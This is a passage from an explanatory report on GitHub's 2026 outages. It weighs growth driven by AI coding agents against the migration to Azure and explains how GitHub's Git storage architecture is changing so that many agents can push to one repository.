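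| 26 August | 2 h 50 min | Actions | A burst of events on an overloaded database |
| 27 August | 2 h 8 min | The Kimi K3 model in Copilot | A fault at the model's provider |

The three capacity failures account for about 21 of the 33 hours. On 26 August, GitHub directly blamed shared systems that had not kept up with the growth of Actions. The other two incidents had little to do with growth in GitHub's traffic. Developers who had chosen Auto were unaffected on 27 August because its automatic routing sent their requests to other models.

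GitHub listed ten incidents in April, nine in May, six in June, eight in July, five in August, two in September and eight in October. These counts are a poor guide to reliability because a month with a seven-hour failure of the whole site can be worse than a month with eight small faults. They also depend on which incidents GitHub considers worth listing. CyberInsider reports 26 incidents for July, presumably because it includes smaller ones.

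September had a record number of commits and the fewest incidents, which is weak evidence against the simple view that more agents mean more outages. It is weak because if incidents occurred independently at the seven-month average of about seven a month, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of the seven months had so few, and because the count returned to eight in October.

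### Growth or the move to Azure

GitHub is moving from its own data centres to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the move is the main rival explanation for its troubles. The August outage began in Central US, the Azure region where GitHub was sending much of its traffic. In its July report, GitHub (2026) aimed to send 70% of read traffic and 30% of write traffic there that quarter.

Azure's share of GitHub's load rose from 12% in May to about 58% in August. That shift alone would have multiplied the load on Azure by almost five. By Fedorov's count, commits roughly doubled between April and August. If the total load grew at a similar rate, the move increased traffic on Azure more than growth did, and a component there was more likely to reach an untested limit.

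But growth also made the move urgent. By August, GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage, and had installed as much hardware in its old data centres as their power supply allowed. At Universe, Parikh put the additions at 4 million cores and 160 petabytes, plus 50 terabits per second of network capacity. According to CyberInsider, GitHub had planned for ten times its earlier capacity before deciding it needed thirty.

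GitHub was also unreliable before Azure carried much of its traffic. In March, GitHub apologised for serious outages on 2 February, 9 February and 5 March, and Azure carried only 12% of the load in May. Traffic on Azure therefore can't explain all of the year's outages, although preparations for the move could have caused some of the earlier ones.

GitHub probably ran short of capacity, in large part because of its growth. It is less certain how much of that growth came from agents, since even pull requests without a detected agent rose by about half between March and September. GitHub's accounts don't show whether the August outage would have happened if the same traffic had stayed in the old data centres.

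### What the old Git system assumed

Git records commits and branches, and GitHub's storage system is built around it. GitHub's *Introducing DGit* (2016) described a design that kept three copies of each repository on different servers and accepted a change once two of those servers had confirmed it. By 2021, each repository had five copies across three data centres, and each update briefly locked all five, according to GitHub (2021).

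Keeping copies of a repository on several servers protects the code if one server fails, and more copies can serve more readers. But each added copy means another server has to take part in every push, so adding capacity for readers can slow down writers.

That tradeoff made sense in 2017, when reads outnumbered writes by about 100 to 1. At the time, GitHub aimed to support "at least a few updates per second in a single repository", which is plenty for a team of people.

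The limit follows from the delay between servers. With only one write at a time, a repository can accept at most

updates per second = 1 / (n × t)

where n is the number of round trips between servers for each update and t is the time per trip. This leaves out the time the servers spend working. A round trip between GitHub's own site and Azure, about 1,600 kilometres apart, takes around 25 milliseconds, and 新智元 reports that each write needs several. With four round trips, an update takes 100 milliseconds and the repository can accept ten a second. Six hundred agents that each push once a minute would use up the whole capacity.

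Pushes slow down well before that point. If they arrive at random, the average wait before an update starts is 50 milliseconds at half the limit and 450 milliseconds at 90% of it. A person would barely notice this, but an agent that pushes after every step waits each time.

The effects of agents and Azure can be partly separated here. The 25-millisecond delay comes from keeping copies in two distant places during the move, and should disappear once all of a repository's copies are close together. The rule of one write at a time existed before the move.

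### Storing code apart from serving it

GitHub presented its new Git architecture at Universe. In the engineering post of 5 November, *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*, Raman and Celenza (2026) write that it is meant to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once.

The main change is that GitHub now keeps the permanent copies in a large storage service in Azure instead of on the servers that answer requests. The storage service is responsible for keeping them safe, so the servers can hold temporary copies. GitHub can add servers when many test runs need the code and remove them afterwards, without the added servers having to take part in every push.

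Pushes also spend less time waiting for each other. A branch is a name that points to its latest commit. 新智元 explains that in the new design, only the step that moves this pointer needs coordination. Uploading the files, checking that they are intact and scanning them for leaked passwords can happen separately for each push. GitHub has also moved the cleanup of old data to other machines, so it no longer competes with developers' requests.

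In internal tests, the new system handled up to 35 times as many writes per second. At that rate, the hypothetical repository above could handle 350 updates a second, enough for 21,000 agents each pushing once a minute. The 35-fold increase was the best result, and it measures total capacity rather than how quickly one developer's push finishes. Agents working on separate branches should benefit most. Agents merging into the main branch still have to move the same pointer one after another.

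GitHub needs to move to its new Git system without shutting down. White and Dye (2026), in *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure*, report that engineers have copied 99.99999% of repositories to Azure. That leaves only around 100 of about a billion, presumably including some of the largest and busiest. For these, GitHub plans "per-reference quorums". A reference is a name, such as a branch name, and a quorum is the number of copies that must agree on a change. The term suggests that servers will agree on each branch separately, so a push to one branch doesn't hold up the others.

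Other companies' experience supports GitHub's view that the old design is itself a problem. *OpenAI Kept Git and Rebuilt Everything Behind It* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt the system behind its main repository to cope with its Codex agents and cut the median delay for a push by about 80%. *Anthropic Builds Its Own Source Control After AI Agents Outgrow Git* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic replaced Git for its main internal repository. Both companies use agents far more than most of GitHub's customers do, so GitLab, a competing host, is a closer comparison. *Scaling Git* (pks-gitlab, 2026) proposes the same separation of storage from serving, so the need for it can't come only from GitHub's move to Azure.

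The new Git system would probably not have prevented the August outage, which began in load balancers and spread through logins. GitHub's separate work on scaling rules, retry limits and service isolation addresses that failure more directly.

Customers will get the new architecture in 2027, according to クラウド Watch's *「GitHub Universe 2026」開幕、最適モデル自動選択機能「Copilot Fusion」のGAを発表* (2026), which gives no month. In a separate project, GitHub expects to finish spreading its service across several Azure regions early that year. In August, Fedorov said the part of the new architecture that lets GitHub serve more readers would roll out gradually, starting with the largest repositories. A small team whose project gets a few pushes an hour may not notice the change.
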